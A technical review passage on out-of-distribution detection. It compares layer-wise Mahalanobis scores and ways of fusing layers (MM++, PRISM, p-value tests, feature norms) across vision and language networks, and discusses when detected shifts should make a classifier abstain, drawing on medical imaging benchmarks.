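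In *MM++*, Hossain, Bhuian and colleagues (2026) test X-Mahalanobis on ViT-B/16 with ImageNet as ID data. They describe the method as a sum of layer scores, whereas Wei and colleagues describe it as a blend of features. X-Mahalanobis had an average AUROC of 94.3% over five OOD datasets, compared with 87.3% for the plain last-layer score and 89.8% for the version with unit-length features. FPR95 was 25.5%, compared with 56.5% and 46.9%.

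These large gains can't be credited to blending alone, because X-Mahalanobis also involved fine-tuning on the ID data, while the last-layer scores used a frozen network. The advantage also depended on the model and data. With EVA02-S14, another pretrained ViT, and a long-tailed version of ImageNet as ID data, X-Mahalanobis averaged 80.1%, compared with 79.2% for the last-layer score with unit-length features.

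### One distance over two layers

MM++ leaves the network frozen. It always uses the last layer, plus one inner layer that it selects using only ID data. At each layer, it computes the share of variance along each principal direction and takes the entropy of these shares. The entropy is high if many directions have similar variance and low if a few dominate. MM++ picks the inner layer where the entropy per feature drops most from the previous layer, because a large drop suggests that the network compresses its features strongly there. It then scales both layers' feature vectors to length 1, joins them and computes one Mahalanobis distance with a shrinkage estimate of the covariance.

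A joint distance can detect combinations of feature values that separate scores miss. Suppose the two features in the earlier example, which have a correlation of 0.8, come from an early layer and a late layer. Their separate scores add up to 2 at both (1, 1) and (1, −1), but the joint distance is much larger at (1, −1).

Hossain and colleagues compared MM++ with the last-layer score on unit-length features, using the long-tailed ImageNet as ID data. Each table cell gives the AUROC for the last layer, then for MM++.

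| OOD data | Kind of shift | ViT-B/16 | EVA02-S14 | Swin-T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NINCO | New classes | 90.4% → 91.3% | 88.4% → 82.1% | 85.9% → 85.6% |
| OpenImage-O | New classes | 95.8% → 96.4% | 96.1% → 87.5% | 93.1% → 92.4% |
| ImageNet-C | Changed appearance | 74.9% → 84.4% | 75.2% → 89.3% | 79.6% → 86.3% |
| ImageNet-ES | Changed appearance | 73.5% → 81.7% | 71.4% → 88.2% | 76.6% → 86.3% |
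| ImageNet-R | Changed appearance | 87.2% → 88.8% | 85.4% → 90.3% | 88.3% → 89.3% |
| ImageNet-V2 | Changed appearance | 59.5% → 60.8% | 58.4% → 65.7% | 59.1% → 60.7% |

The pattern resembles that in convolutional networks. The inner layer helped most with ImageNet-C, which adds blur, noise and other corruptions, and with ImageNet-ES. It made little difference to detecting new classes on ViT-B/16 and Swin-T, and made them considerably harder to detect on EVA02-S14. ImageNet-V2 consists of new photographs of the same classes, so AUROCs near 60% are unsurprising. Hossain and colleagues call the four changed-appearance sets near-OOD and the two new-class sets far-OOD. This differs from common usage, since other benchmarks count NINCO as near-OOD.

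Some of the improvement comes from shrinkage rather than the extra layer. On ImageNet-C with ViT-B/16, adding the inner layer with a pseudo-inverse raised AUROC only from 74.9% to 76.1%. Replacing the pseudo-inverse with shrinkage then raised it to 84.4%. The comparison doesn't include the last layer alone with shrinkage, so it doesn't separate the two effects. In another test on the same network, AUROC rose markedly when MM++ went from one layer to two, dropped at three and recovered somewhat with more. If the one-layer version also used shrinkage, the gain from the second layer shows that the inner layer contributed.

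The running sum may explain why shrinkage mattered so much. The two layers share every contribution up to the inner layer, so many features in one are nearly copies of features in the other. The differences between them have so little variance that, without shrinkage, the Mahalanobis distance gives them very large weights.

#### Pretraining matters more than the architecture

Hossain and colleagues repeated the changed-appearance tests on 28 transformers, and MM++ beat the last-layer score on 17 of them. Across five ViT-B/16 models with different pretraining data or training recipes, the change in average AUROC ranged from a gain of 6.4 points to a loss of 3.3. Both of these models were trained on ImageNet-21K, with different recipes. The four EVA02 models gained between 4 and 13 points, while a large SigLIP model, trained on images and text, lost 5.7.

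MM++ slightly lowered AUROC on seven of the eight DeiT3 models, which are ViTs trained with strong image alterations such as blending two pictures. Hossain and colleagues suggest that this training makes the inner layers more similar to the last one, so using them adds little. Meza De la Jara and colleagues give much the same explanation for why averaging layers hardly helped their label-trained ViTs. This similarity doesn't explain the larger losses elsewhere, and knowing that a model is a transformer isn't enough to predict whether its inner layers will help.

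Extra layers also helped on industrial images. Krumpl and colleagues tested CCT-7, a small transformer that begins with convolutions, on four inspection tasks. Average AUROC was 79.0% for the plain last-layer score and 86.1% with unit-length features. PRISM, their method that models features from several depths together, reached 94.7%. Its FPR95 was 16.1%, compared with 43.5% for the unit-length version. PRISM also measures what lies outside the main directions of the ID features, so the extra layers were only part of the change.

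### Language models

Language transformers have the same running sum, with pieces of words as tokens. Early work focused mostly on which distance to use. In *Revisiting Mahalanobis Distance for Transformer-Based Out-of-Domain Detection*, Podolskiy, Lipin and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned transformers to classify requests to a chatbot and found that Mahalanobis distance detected unfamiliar requests far better than Euclidean distance.

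Xu, Ren and colleagues (2021), in *Unsupervised Out-of-Domain Detection via Pre-trained Transformers*, used every layer instead of choosing one. Their detector computes a squared Mahalanobis distance $M_l(x)$ at each layer, so a 12-layer model turns a text into 12 numbers. A one-class support vector machine, trained only on ID texts, then learns a weight $w_l$ for each layer and scores the text by

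$$\sum_l w_l M_l(x).$$

This avoids calibration on OOD examples, but the weights reflect how distances vary among familiar texts. The layer most useful for those texts may not be the one that reacts to an unfamiliar text.

The weighted sum of the layers' distances would equal a joint distance over all layers, with each layer's covariance scaled according to its weight, if features from different layers were uncorrelated. In a transformer they are usually strongly correlated, because neighbouring layers share most of the running sum. A deviation that enters at the second layer and stays in the running sum can raise the distance at every later layer, so the detector may count that deviation many times but count one that appears only at the last layer once.

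## Choosing or combining layers when the shift is unknown

With examples of the shift a detector will face, one can measure AUROC at each layer and keep the best one. Most of the best-layer results above come from this procedure, so they show what a layer can detect but not how to find that layer in advance. A hospital installing a detector has plenty of ID scans and at most some OOD scans of kinds someone has already anticipated. Methods for choosing or combining layers range from those that need realistic examples of the shift to those that need only ID data.

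### Calibrating on example outliers

Outlier calibration needs a trained network, ID data and a set of example OOD images. The simplest version computes the Mahalanobis score at every layer and keeps the layer that best separates the two groups, much as Abdelzad and colleagues chose their early layer. Lee and colleagues instead kept several layers and learned a weight for each. If $M_l(x)$ is the score at layer $l$, their detector outputs

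$$\sum_l \alpha_l M_l(x).$$

Logistic regression finds the weights $\alpha_l$ that best predict whether an image is ID or OOD from its layer scores. The output is a single score with a single threshold.

The weakness is that the weights are fitted to the shift in the calibration set. If the example outliers are blurred photographs, they give logistic regression no basis for weighting a late layer that would help detect new objects. It can even give a layer a negative weight, so that unusual features in that layer make an image score as more familiar. In Anthony and Kamnitsas's experiment with squares and rings, the best weights for one mark worsened detection of the other in the same network.

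Krumpl and colleagues found the same instability on large benchmarks. They fitted weights for the four stages of a ResNet, using one OOD dataset at a time for calibration, and tested each set of weights on all the OOD datasets in the benchmark. The weights favoured shallow stages for MIDOG (tissue slides), middle stages for PhaKIR (endoscopic surgery videos) and deep stages for ImageNet. They also differed between SSB-hard and NINCO, two near-OOD sets for ImageNet that both consist of new classes.

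The calibrated sum appears in benchmarks as MDSEns. On the medical benchmark OpenMIBOOD, it had an average AUROC of 98.4%, compared with 83.5% for the penultimate-layer score. On ImageNet with a ResNet50, it had only 54.4%, compared with 89.8% for the penultimate-layer score. The low ImageNet result evidently came from poorly calibrated weights, not from missing information. Averaging the last stage of a ResNet50 over its positions gives the penultimate features, so a sum with all its weight on that stage should have come close to 89.8%.

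The medical result is still the best of any method in that comparison. Calibration is a reasonable choice if the examples represent the coming shift, for instance if a hospital already has test scans from the machine it is about to install.

### Making outliers from the training images

If no real outliers are available, the training images can supply artificial ones. Yu, Shin and colleagues (2022), in *Block Selection Method for Using Feature Norm in Out-of-distribution Detection*, cut each training image into a three-by-three grid and shuffled the tiles like a jigsaw puzzle. Their score is not a Mahalanobis distance but a measure of how strongly a block of layers responds. For each channel $k$ it computes

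$$a_k = \sqrt{\sum_p \max\big(h_k(p),0\big)^2},$$

where $h_k(p)$ is the channel's value at position $p$, and then averages $a_k$ over the channels. They call the result the feature norm and expect it to be larger for familiar images. For every block, the method divides the norm of each intact image by the norm of its scrambled copy and averages these ratios over the training set. It outputs the block with the largest average ratio, and the detector then uses the norm at that block.

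The method relies on scrambled images resembling the coming shift. Scrambling breaks up objects but keeps the colours and most of the fine texture, so it imitates a new class much better than a new camera. The method also favours late blocks almost by construction. The norm ignores position, as a channel average does, so moving the tiles barely changes it at an early block. Filters there do respond to the new edges between tiles, but this raises the norm of the scrambled image and lowers the ratio.

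The choices Yu and colleagues report fit this reasoning. The method chose the last block in two of six networks, the next to last in three and the third from last in one. *EOOD* (2025) ranks blocks by a different, entropy-based ratio, also computed on scrambled images. For a 28-layer wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, it chose the tenth block whether it cut the images into 4, 9 or 16 tiles, and that block detected OOD images best. The number of tiles therefore seems to matter little, but all these scrambled images imitate the same kind of shift.

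Results with the feature norm are uneven. With a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10, its FPR95 was 7% on house numbers, compared with 30% for the energy score at the output. On Places365, which contains scene photographs, it was 63%, compared with 44% for energy. Yu and colleagues attribute the difference to image complexity, since house numbers are simpler than CIFAR-10 photographs and activate few filters, while scenes are about as complex as CIFAR-10 photographs. Krumpl and colleagues measured an average AUROC of 93.3% for the feature norm with CIFAR-10 as ID data, but only 36.0% on ICONIC-444, a benchmark of industrial inspection images. An AUROC that far below 50% means that OOD images usually had larger norms than ID images, the opposite of what the score assumes.

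That failure may come more from the norm than from the choice of block. A Mahalanobis detector could use only the selection step, choosing the layer whose distances best separate scrambled images from intact ones. But selecting with blurred or recoloured training images instead would probably favour an earlier layer, so the user would still have to guess the kind of shift.

### Adding the layers' scores

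A sum of layer scores needs only ID data. The detector fits means and a covariance at each layer and computes the scores of a set of ID images. If the scores at layer $l$ have mean $m_l$ and standard deviation $s_l$, a new image gets the total score

$$\sum_l \frac{M_l(x)-m_l}{s_l}.$$

Standardising the scores in this way stops a wide layer from dominating. The output is again one score with one threshold.

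The sum weights every layer equally, including layers that don't respond to the shift. Suppose the standardised scores are independent and normally distributed, and a shift raises one of them by 3. That layer alone would have an AUROC of about 98%. The sum of four layers also rises by 3, but its standard deviation is 2, so AUROC falls to 86%. With nine layers it falls to 76%. Adding scores works better for a shift that appears weakly at many depths. If each of four scores rises by 1, a single layer has an AUROC of 76% and the sum has 92%.

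A sum of layer scores can also miss a shift completely. *Multiple Testing Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Magesh, Veeravalli and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with two independent scores, both standard normal for ID inputs. If a shift raises one by 1 and lowers the other by 1, the sum's distribution does not change. Shifts do sometimes lower a layer's score in practice. In González and colleagues' lung scans, blurred and otherwise altered images usually scored as more typical than the originals at the first encoder block.

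#### Dropping the last hidden layer

In Anthony and Kamnitsas's pacemaker test, an equal-weight sum of layer scores from a ResNet18 had an AUROC of 64.5%. Dropping the last hidden layer from the sum raised the AUROC to 71.4%, not far below the best single module's 75.1%. Dropping that layer also raised the AUROC by 1 to 6 points for women's scans and in the VGG16.

The 7-point gain is larger than expected from removing one uninformative score. In a standardised sum of five independent scores, removing a useless one would raise AUROC from about 69% to 71.4%. The paper doesn't mention standardising these sums, so the last hidden layer may have lowered AUROC further because its scores varied more than those of the other layers. Leaving it out isn't a general rule, because nothing in the ID data indicates that it should be removed, and it may be the most useful layer in the sum for detecting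 new classes.

#### MahaAD and FRODO

Rippel and colleagues detected industrial defects with an equal-weight sum of unsquared distances, a method since named MahaAD. *Data Invariants to Understand Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) describes its use of several layers as a way to capture regularities at different image scales. In Rippel and colleagues' tests, the sum did worse than the best level but slightly better than the deepest one, which had an AUROC of 93.1%. With a ResNet34, the sum reached 88.2% and the best level 90.4%.

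In *Unsupervised out-of-distribution detection for safer robotically guided retinal microsurgery* (2023), Jungo, Doorenbos and colleagues applied MahaAD to depth scans from a probe inside a surgical needle. They fitted it to 334 good scans from pig eyes, using nine levels of a network pretrained on ImageNet. They also trained a classifier to recognise scans with artificial noise, smoothing, shifts and intensity changes. The classifier matched MahaAD on a mixture of corruptions that included these four. It did worse on corruptions it had not seen, especially zooming and inserted rectangles, and much worse on 258 real faulty scans. This is good evidence against relying on artificial outliers. It is weaker evidence about combining layers, because Jungo and colleagues didn't test the levels separately.

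Çallı, Murphy and colleagues (2019) first tested single layers for *FRODO*, a similar detector for medical images. They trained a ResNet50 to find emphysema in frontal chest X-rays and used side views, other body parts and badly framed images as OOD data. Detection improved up to a middle layer, where AUROC reached 99%, and then declined. Using the highest softmax probability instead gave an AUROC of 80%. As the researchers point out, the ID and OOD images came from different sources, so the layer may have detected the source as well as the wrong view.

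A later version of FRODO averages the scores of all convolutional layers. Lambert, Forbes and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-layer Aggregation as a key to feature-based OOD detection*, tested it on about 7,800 brain and body scans of 20 OOD types. The underlying network outlined brain tumours in one type of MRI scan. They compared FRODO with González and colleagues' Mahalanobis detector, which keeps up to 10,000 numbers per layer. They applied that detector once at the end of the encoder and once with scores averaged over all layers. The table gives AUROC.

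| OOD scans | End of encoder | All layers, up to 10,000 numbers each | FRODO: all layers, one number per channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated artefacts and alterations | 89% | 92% | 95% |
| Other types of brain scan | 97% | 96% | 99% |
| Other diseases or healthy brains | 28% | 58% | 92% |
| Other body parts | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| All | 79% | 86% | 95% |

Lambert and colleagues conclude that detectors with many layers are more accurate and more robust than those with one. The average supports this, although adding layers lowered AUROC for simulated patient motion from 76% to 71%. But the rise from 86% to 95% came from better pooling, since both detectors in that comparison use all the layers and differ in how much they reduce each layer's feature maps. This reduction matters because Lambert and colleagues fitted all detectors to 200 scans, far too few to estimate a covariance matrix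 for thousands of features. Better pooling raised the overall AUROC slightly more than the extra layers did.

FRODO's performance also depends on the network. Its overall AUROC was 95% with the Attention U-Net used in the table but 86% with a VNet, another common segmentation network.

### A separate detector at each depth

Instead of adding scores, a system can run several detectors and flag an image if any of them objects. Anthony and Kamnitsas call their version multi-branch Mahalanobis. It divides the network into parts, or branches, at the points where the feature maps shrink. For branch $b$, with its set of modules $L_b$, it computes

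$$D_b(x) = \sum_{l\in L_b}\frac{M_l(x)-m_l}{s_l},$$

where $m_l$ and $s_l$ come from the training images. A ResNet18 has four branches, so the output is four scores, each with its own threshold. The user no longer has to know which depth will respond, but must accept the extra false alarms that come with several chances to raise one.

#### The cost in false alarms

Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection with Multitesting-based Layer-wise Feature Fusion*, give the cost for $m$ independent detectors. If each wrongly flags a share $\alpha$ of ID images, together they flag

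$$1-(1-\alpha)^m.$$

If four independent detectors each flag 5% of ID images, together they flag 18.5%, and sixteen such detectors flag 56%. To keep the combined rate for four detectors at 5%, each can flag only $1-0.95^{1/4}$, or about 1.3%.

Scores from different layers of one network are not independent. If they tend to be high for the same images, four detectors that each flag 5% of ID images will together flag between 5% and 18.5%. Setting each detector to flag 1.25% guarantees a combined rate of at most 5% whatever the dependence, because the combined rate can't exceed the sum of the individual rates. A less conservative method is to raise all the thresholds together until the detectors jointly flag 5% of a held-out set of ID images.

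Strict thresholds need more ID data, since only about 12 of 1,000 ID images lie beyond a threshold set for a 1.25% false-alarm rate. For a single level, Rippel and colleagues describe taking the threshold from the chi-squared distribution instead. With 64 channels and the same false-alarm rate, the threshold would be a squared distance of about 92. This works only if the features are Gaussian and the covariance estimate is good, so setting the threshold on held-out images is safer.

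Separate detectors can outperform a sum of scores even with stricter thresholds. For the same example of four independent, normally distributed scores, the following table gives the share of OOD images that each rule detects at a total false-alarm rate of 5%.

| Shift | One layer | Sum of four | Any of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| One score rises by 3 | 91% if it is the right layer, 5% if not | 44% | 79% |
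| All four scores rise by 1 | 26% | 64% | 37% |

Separate detectors are better for shifts that strongly affect one depth, and summing scores across layers is better for shifts that affect all depths a little. A single layer is best only if the user picks the right one.

Anthony and Kamnitsas tested the four-detector system on a ResNet18 trained on men's scans without devices. The OOD images were women's scans and scans with pacemakers. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of ID images accepted and the share of OOD images flagged. Over both shifts, the four detectors reached 71.40%, compared with 68.14% for a sum with tuned layer weights and 67.64% for an equal-weight sum without the last hidden layer.

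Anthony and Kamnitsas set the four thresholds by grid search using the same two shifts, and they describe the result as an upper bound. It shows that one set of thresholds can serve two different shifts better than one set of weights, but not that thresholds set on ID data alone would have the same advantage. An accuracy of 71% also leaves many errors.

#### Combining p-values

Li and colleagues looked for ways to combine layers that fall between flagging an image when any layer's detector flags it and summing the layers' scores. They convert each layer's score into a p-value, the share of held-out ID images that look at least as unusual at that layer. For ID images, p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 at every layer, so layers of different widths can be compared without assuming anything about how their scores are distributed.

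One of their rules follows the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. It sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest and flags the image if, for some $k$, the $k$-th value is at most $\alpha k/m$. Another uses Fisher's method, which computes

$$F=-2\sum_{l=1}^m \ln p_l$$

and flags the image if $F$ exceeds the upper 5% point of a chi-squared distribution with $2m$ degrees of freedom. With four layers that limit is 15.5.

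The two rules can disagree. Suppose an image is very unusual at one layer (p = 0.004) but ordinary at the other three (p = 0.5 each). Benjamini–Hochberg flags it because 0.004 is below 0.05/4 = 0.0125. Fisher's method sums the evidence across layers and accepts the image, because the result, $F=15.2$, is below its threshold. That threshold assumes the layers are independent, so correlated layers can produce more false alarms than intended.

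Fisher's method did best overall in Li and colleagues' tests, cutting average FPR95 on CIFAR-10 from 24.1% at the last layer to 7.5%. However, the tests used the distance to the nearest training images rather than the Mahalanobis distance. The OOD data also included the resized LSUN images, whose artefacts make them easy to detect from early layers.

Magesh and colleagues combined Mahalanobis scores and proved a limit on false alarms that holds for any dependence between layers. With $n$ held-out ID images, they compute the p-value at each layer as

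$$\hat p_l=\frac{1+\text{number of held-out images with a score at least as high}}{1+n}.$$

They then apply the Benjamini–Hochberg rule with stricter limits. For $K$ scores, they divide each limit by

$$C(K)=(1+\varepsilon)\sum_{j=1}^K\frac1j.$$

The sum allows for any dependence between the layers' p-values, and the constant $\varepsilon$ allows for the chance that the held-out images are unrepresentative. A smaller $\varepsilon$ makes the test more sensitive but requires more held-out images. With five layers, $\varepsilon=1$ and a permitted false-alarm rate of 10%, an image flagged by only one layer needs a p-value below about 0.0044 at that layer. Without these two corrections, 0.02 would be enough.

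The next table compares the combined Mahalanobis scores with the penultimate-layer score for networks trained on CIFAR-10. It gives the share of OOD images detected at a false-alarm rate of 10%.

| OOD data | ResNet34, penultimate | ResNet34, five layers | DenseNet, penultimate | DenseNet, four layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 82.8% | 87.9% | 93.0% | 93.2% |
| ImageNet | 85.5% | 96.9% | 82.8% | 95.2% |
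| LSUN | 91.0% | 98.1% | 84.1% | 96.4% |
| iSUN | 90.0% | 97.2% | 83.2% | 95.3% |

The combination did better in every case and needed no OOD data for calibration. In the ResNet34, the second, third and fifth layers detected ImageNet, LSUN and iSUN images but rarely house numbers, which the fourth layer detected more often, so no single layer would have worked equally well on all four datasets. The previous results that favored early layers came from these same small photographs, so the gains may be smaller on less artificial shifts.

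The guarantee covers only ID images. No method can promise to detect a given share of OOD images without knowing something about them.

### Fusing the features before measuring distance

Fusion joins the features of several layers and fits one statistical model to the result, again using only ID data. MM++ does this with two layers of a transformer. PRISM, the method of Krumpl and colleagues, uses layers from the whole depth of the network, such as the four stages of a ResNet. It works as follows:

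1. Average each layer's output over its positions or tokens, which gives one vector $z^{(l)}$ per layer.
2. Scale each vector to length 1 and join them into one long vector, $z=[z^{(1)}/\lVert z^{(1)}\rVert,\dots,z^{(L)}/\lVert z^{(L)}\rVert]$.
3. Find the 512 principal directions in which the joined training vectors vary most, and collect them in a matrix $W$. With $\mu$ as the mean of all training vectors, the position of an image along these directions is $u=W^\top(z-\mu)$.
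4. Fit class means and a shared covariance to the values of $u$ for the training images, and compute the Mahalanobis score in this smaller space, $s_{\text{proj}}=\min_c\,(u-\mu_c)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(u-\mu_c)$.
5. Compute the squared length of what the 512 directions leave out, $s_{\text{res}}=\lVert z-\mu\rVert^2-\lVert u\rVert^2$.
6. Multiply the two. A larger product $s_{\text{proj}}\cdot s_{\text{res}}$ means a more unusual image.

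The stages of a ResNet50 together have 3,840 channels, so a covariance matrix for the joined vector would have about 7.4 million distinct entries. Reducing the vector to 512 directions cuts this to about 131,000. The fifth step recovers some of the information that the reduction discards, which matters because OOD images often differ in directions where training images hardly vary.

Multiplying the terms makes a weight between them unnecessary, since changing the units of either term multiplies every image's score by the same constant. But a small value of one term can offset a large value of the other. If typical ID values are 500 for the projected distance and 0.1 for the remainder, an image with values of 1,000 and 0.05 gets the same score as a typical ID image.

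#### Which steps help

Krumpl and colleagues compared PRISM with simpler versions. The figures are averages over ImageNet, the medical benchmark and the industrial one.

| Method | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| Penultimate layer, unit-length features (MDS++) | 88.37% | 39.44% |
| The same score at each layer, combined with equal weights | 90.12% | 32.06% |
| One Mahalanobis score on the joined features | 92.81% | 24.84% |
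| PRISM | 93.47% | 23.65% |
| PRISM without scaling to length 1 | 87.87% | 36.82% |

Combining the layers' features before measuring the distance improved detection more than adding the layers' scores did, probably because a joint covariance matrix accounts for correlations between layers. PRISM's remaining steps added only 0.7 points.

Scaling to length 1 matters much more. Making all of one layer's features ten times larger would not change a Mahalanobis distance, but it could change the principal directions, because they are chosen for having the most variance. Without the scaling, a layer with large activations can take up most of the 512 directions. The number of directions matters less, as average AUROC stayed between 93.0% and 93.5% for anything from 128 to 768.

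The averages hide large differences between benchmarks.

| Benchmark | MDS++ AUROC | PRISM AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 89.4% | 89.9% |
| Medical (OpenMIBOOD) | 84.1% | 94.9% |
| Industrial (ICONIC-444) | 91.6% | 95.7% |

Most of PRISM's advantage comes from the medical images, where calibrated weights still did better than PRISM. On ImageNet the average is almost unchanged, because gains and losses on different OOD datasets cancel. With a ResNet50, PRISM raised AUROC on textures from 94.7% to 97.8%, and on pictures of clothing from 95.4% to 99.4%. On NINCO it lowered AUROC from 86.4% to 83.4%.

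PRISM's largest loss is on SSB-hard, whose classes closely resemble those of ImageNet. Its AUROC was 68.82%, compared with 75.44% for MDS++ and 75.47% for the relative Mahalanobis score (RMDS), which both use only the penultimate layer. At the FPR95 threshold, PRISM accepted 83% of the OOD images and RMDS accepted 71%. PRISM probably did worse because the early features are much the same for SSB-hard and ImageNet classes, so they add variation that doesn't help separate the two. Some SSB-hard images arguably belong to ImageNet classes, such as a cruise liner that PRISM matched with "ocean liner", but such images limit every detector and so don't explain the gap.

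The same thing happened with a network trained on CIFAR-100 and tested on CIFAR-10 images, where PRISM reached 70.6% and RMDS 77.8%. A user who expects both new cameras and closely related new classes could run PRISM alongside RMDS and set each to a 2.5% false-alarm rate. Krumpl and colleagues didn't test this pairing. PRISM's running time would not be an obstacle, since PRISM itself adds less than 1% for batches of 16 or more images.

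## When a detected shift should make a model abstain

The comparisons so far measure how well each layer separates ID from OOD inputs. A hospital that runs a detector also has to decide what to do after an alarm. Often the system abstains, meaning it withholds its answer and passes the case to a person. Whether this helps depends on how well the classifier would have done on those cases.

Suppose a classifier is 88% accurate on scans from a new scanner, and an early-layer detector flags 95% of those scans. If the system abstains on every flagged scan, it refuses 950 out of 1,000. If the flags are unrelated to the classifier's mistakes, the classifier would have been right on about 836 of those 950. The system answers the other 50 and gets about 44 right, so although the detector catches nearly all the scans from the new scanner, accuracy on the answered scans is still 88%.

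If each answer has a 12% chance of being wrong, referring the case is still the better choice when an error would do more than 1/0.12, or about 8.3, times as much harm as a referral.

Now suppose that accuracy on the new scanner is only 60%, and that a penultimate-layer score is unaffected by the scanner and flags only its usual 5% of scans. The system answers 950 scans and gets about 380 wrong. The early-layer detector would have prevented most of these errors. AUROC doesn't distinguish between these two situations because it doesn't depend on the classifier's accuracy.

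### Whether a change in appearance should raise an alarm

OpenOOD v1.5 includes a "full-spectrum" evaluation, which adds covariate-shifted images of known classes to the ID test set. Zhang and colleagues argue that a good system should still recognise a blurry dog as a dog, so the detector should accept these images and flag only new classes. All the methods they tested performed much worse on this task than on the standard one.

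Many of the gains from early layers count as faults under full-spectrum evaluation. For example, MM++ has a higher AUROC on blurred and noisy ImageNet photographs, which is a fault if the detector is supposed to accept them.

Gutbrod and colleagues disagree with merging the two groups and would rather measure detection and generalisation separately, because a combined score hides which one failed. They also point out that medical training data are scarce and privacy rules restrict access to them, so a hospital may be unable to make its classifier robust to a new scanner. In that case, detecting the scanner can be more useful than trying to generalise to it. OpenMIBOOD therefore scores covariate-shifted images as a group the detector should distinguish from ID data. For brain MRI, this group includes scans from another scanner and scans of a different MRI type, and a model may well classify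 the first correctly but not the second.

Much of this disagreement comes from different assumptions about the classifier. Accepting the blurry dog is sensible if the network still recognises dogs through the blur. Hong and colleagues repeat a proposal to count only shifts in factors that matter to the task, so a new background would count for a scene classifier but not for an object classifier. This rule works for backgrounds but is less useful for a new scanner, because nobody can tell from the task alone whether the new images will lower accuracy.

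Failure detection, as Yang and colleagues describe it, avoids the problem by counting an input as ID if the classifier gets it right and as OOD if it gets it wrong. They cite several studies in which no modern detector beat the highest softmax probability under this definition. They also show that a harmless shift can affect late features. Zooming in on a photograph of an ostrich left the network's prediction unchanged, but two detectors that use the penultimate layer ranked the image 38% and 40% lower in familiarity. Choosing a late layer therefore reduces alarms caused by changes in appearance but doesn't eliminate them.

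### Depth and loss of accuracy

Postels, Blum and colleagues (2020), in *The Hidden Uncertainty in a Neural Network's Activations*, compared layers by whether their out-of-distribution scores rise as the network's accuracy falls. They reduced the dimension of each layer's features with principal component analysis and fitted a mixture of five Gaussians per class, a method closely related to the Mahalanobis score. To simulate shift, they rotated images of handwritten digits in steps of 20 degrees and added increasing noise to images of house numbers.

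Scores from shallow layers flagged the altered images sooner than scores from deep layers. The deep-layer scores rose more slowly and behaved like deep ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout, two established methods that estimate uncertainty from how much several versions of a network disagree. Postels and colleagues call the shallow scores more conservative, because a system using them would refuse more images.

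But shallow layers don't always respond first. The next table gives AUROC for a ResNet18 trained on house numbers. Layer 34 has only ten features, so it is probably the classifier's output.

| OOD data | Layer 1 | Layer 19 | Layer 34 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 99.1% | 93.4% | 90.7% |
| House numbers with noise | 100% | 98.6% | 90.3% |
| House numbers rotated by 90° | 61.5% | 68.9% | 91.8% |
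| House numbers flipped upside down | 50.6% | 55.1% | 70.8% |

Rotating the digits onto their sides keeps the colours and strokes but presumably makes the digits much harder to read. An early-layer detector would accept most of these images. This is the same dangerous failure as in the example with 60% accuracy, except that here the early layer misses the shift.

Another experiment by Postels and colleagues shows that AUROC and accuracy are only loosely connected. They retrained the networks with a penalty that forced the features to retain enough information to reconstruct the image. Larger penalties made the detectors more sensitive, raising AUROC on altered images, but the networks' accuracy on the same images hardly changed. These are small images with artificial changes, so the results support the distinction between detection and accuracy better than they support using any particular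 layer.

### Rulers, annotations and wrong diagnoses

Anthony and Kamnitsas (2024), in *Evaluating Reliability in Medical DNNs*, tested an early layer on real artefacts. They trained networks on skin photographs without rulers and on breast ultrasound images without annotations, then used images with rulers or annotations as OOD data. They computed the Mahalanobis score from module 5, near the start of the network, and compared it with 15 other scores, including the highest softmax probability.

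The table gives two AUROCs for each score. One measures how well the score separates marked images from unmarked ones, and the other how well it separates wrong diagnoses from correct ones.

| Data and network | Mahalanobis, artefacts | Mahalanobis, errors | Softmax, artefacts | Softmax, errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin, ResNet18 | 76.9% | 62.1% | 49.3% | 64.0% |
| Skin, VGG16 | 72.5% | 57.8% | 51.9% | 62.0% |
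| Breast, ResNet18 | 77.1% | 52.7% | 55.8% | 66.3% |
| Breast, VGG16 | 72.5% | 52.2% | 52.4% | 62.4% |

The early layer was much better at finding the marks, but the softmax probability was better at finding errors in all four cases. On the breast images, the early-layer distance was close to chance at finding errors, much like the detector in the scanner example. Anthony and Kamnitsas report that error detection stayed weak whichever layer they used, but they don't give the figures. If so, moving to a later layer won't by itself make the distance a good predictor of errors.

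They also tested a VGG16 that abstains from diagnosing images flagged by a score. Abstaining by Mahalanobis score removed many marked images but could make the remaining diagnoses less accurate. Abstaining by softmax probability raised accuracy but left the share of marked images about the same.

A correct diagnosis can still be untrustworthy if it depends on a ruler or annotation in the image. Anthony and Kamnitsas covered each of the 478 rulers and annotations with pixels from elsewhere in the same image and ran the network again. Some diagnoses were correct only when the mark was present. Abstaining when softmax probability was low increased the share of these cases among the remaining marked images, because a mark can raise the network's confidence. These diagnoses count as successes in failure detection, but they could become errors at a hospital where rulers appear in different cases.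 This is a good reason to detect artefacts even when accuracy looks unaffected.

They recommend refusing an image if either score flags it. In their tests, this gave more accurate diagnoses with fewer marked images, but it also refused more cases.

### Error rates at each level of coverage

A risk-coverage curve measures the benefit of abstaining more directly. A score ranks the $n$ inputs from most to least trustworthy, and the model answers only the top $k$. For each $k$, the curve plots the error rate among those answers (the risk) against the share answered, $k/n$ (the coverage). The area under the curve, AURC, is the average risk over all values of $k$, so lower is better. If the model misclassifies one of four images, the AURC is 6% when the score ranks that image last (risks of 0, 0, 0 and 1/4) and 52% when it ranks that image first (risks of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4).

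Heng and Soh (2025), in *Know When to Abstain*, used this measure on test sets that mix ordinary and covariate-shifted inputs. They argue that the ideal score is a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable an input is among those the model gets right and among those it gets wrong. The plain Mahalanobis score doesn't make this comparison. Their version, Δ-MDS, fits one set of means and covariance to the training images that the model classifies correctly and another to those it misclassifies. It then takes the difference

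$$M_{\text{right}}(x)-M_{\text{wrong}}(x).$$

If a new scanner moves an image equally far from both groups, say to a distance of 900 from each, the difference between the two distances is zero and the scanner doesn't affect the score.

The table gives AURC for an accurate ImageNet classifier (EVA), a CLIP model, and a language model that rates product reviews. The values for EVA and the CLIP model are averages over ordinary and shifted versions of ImageNet.

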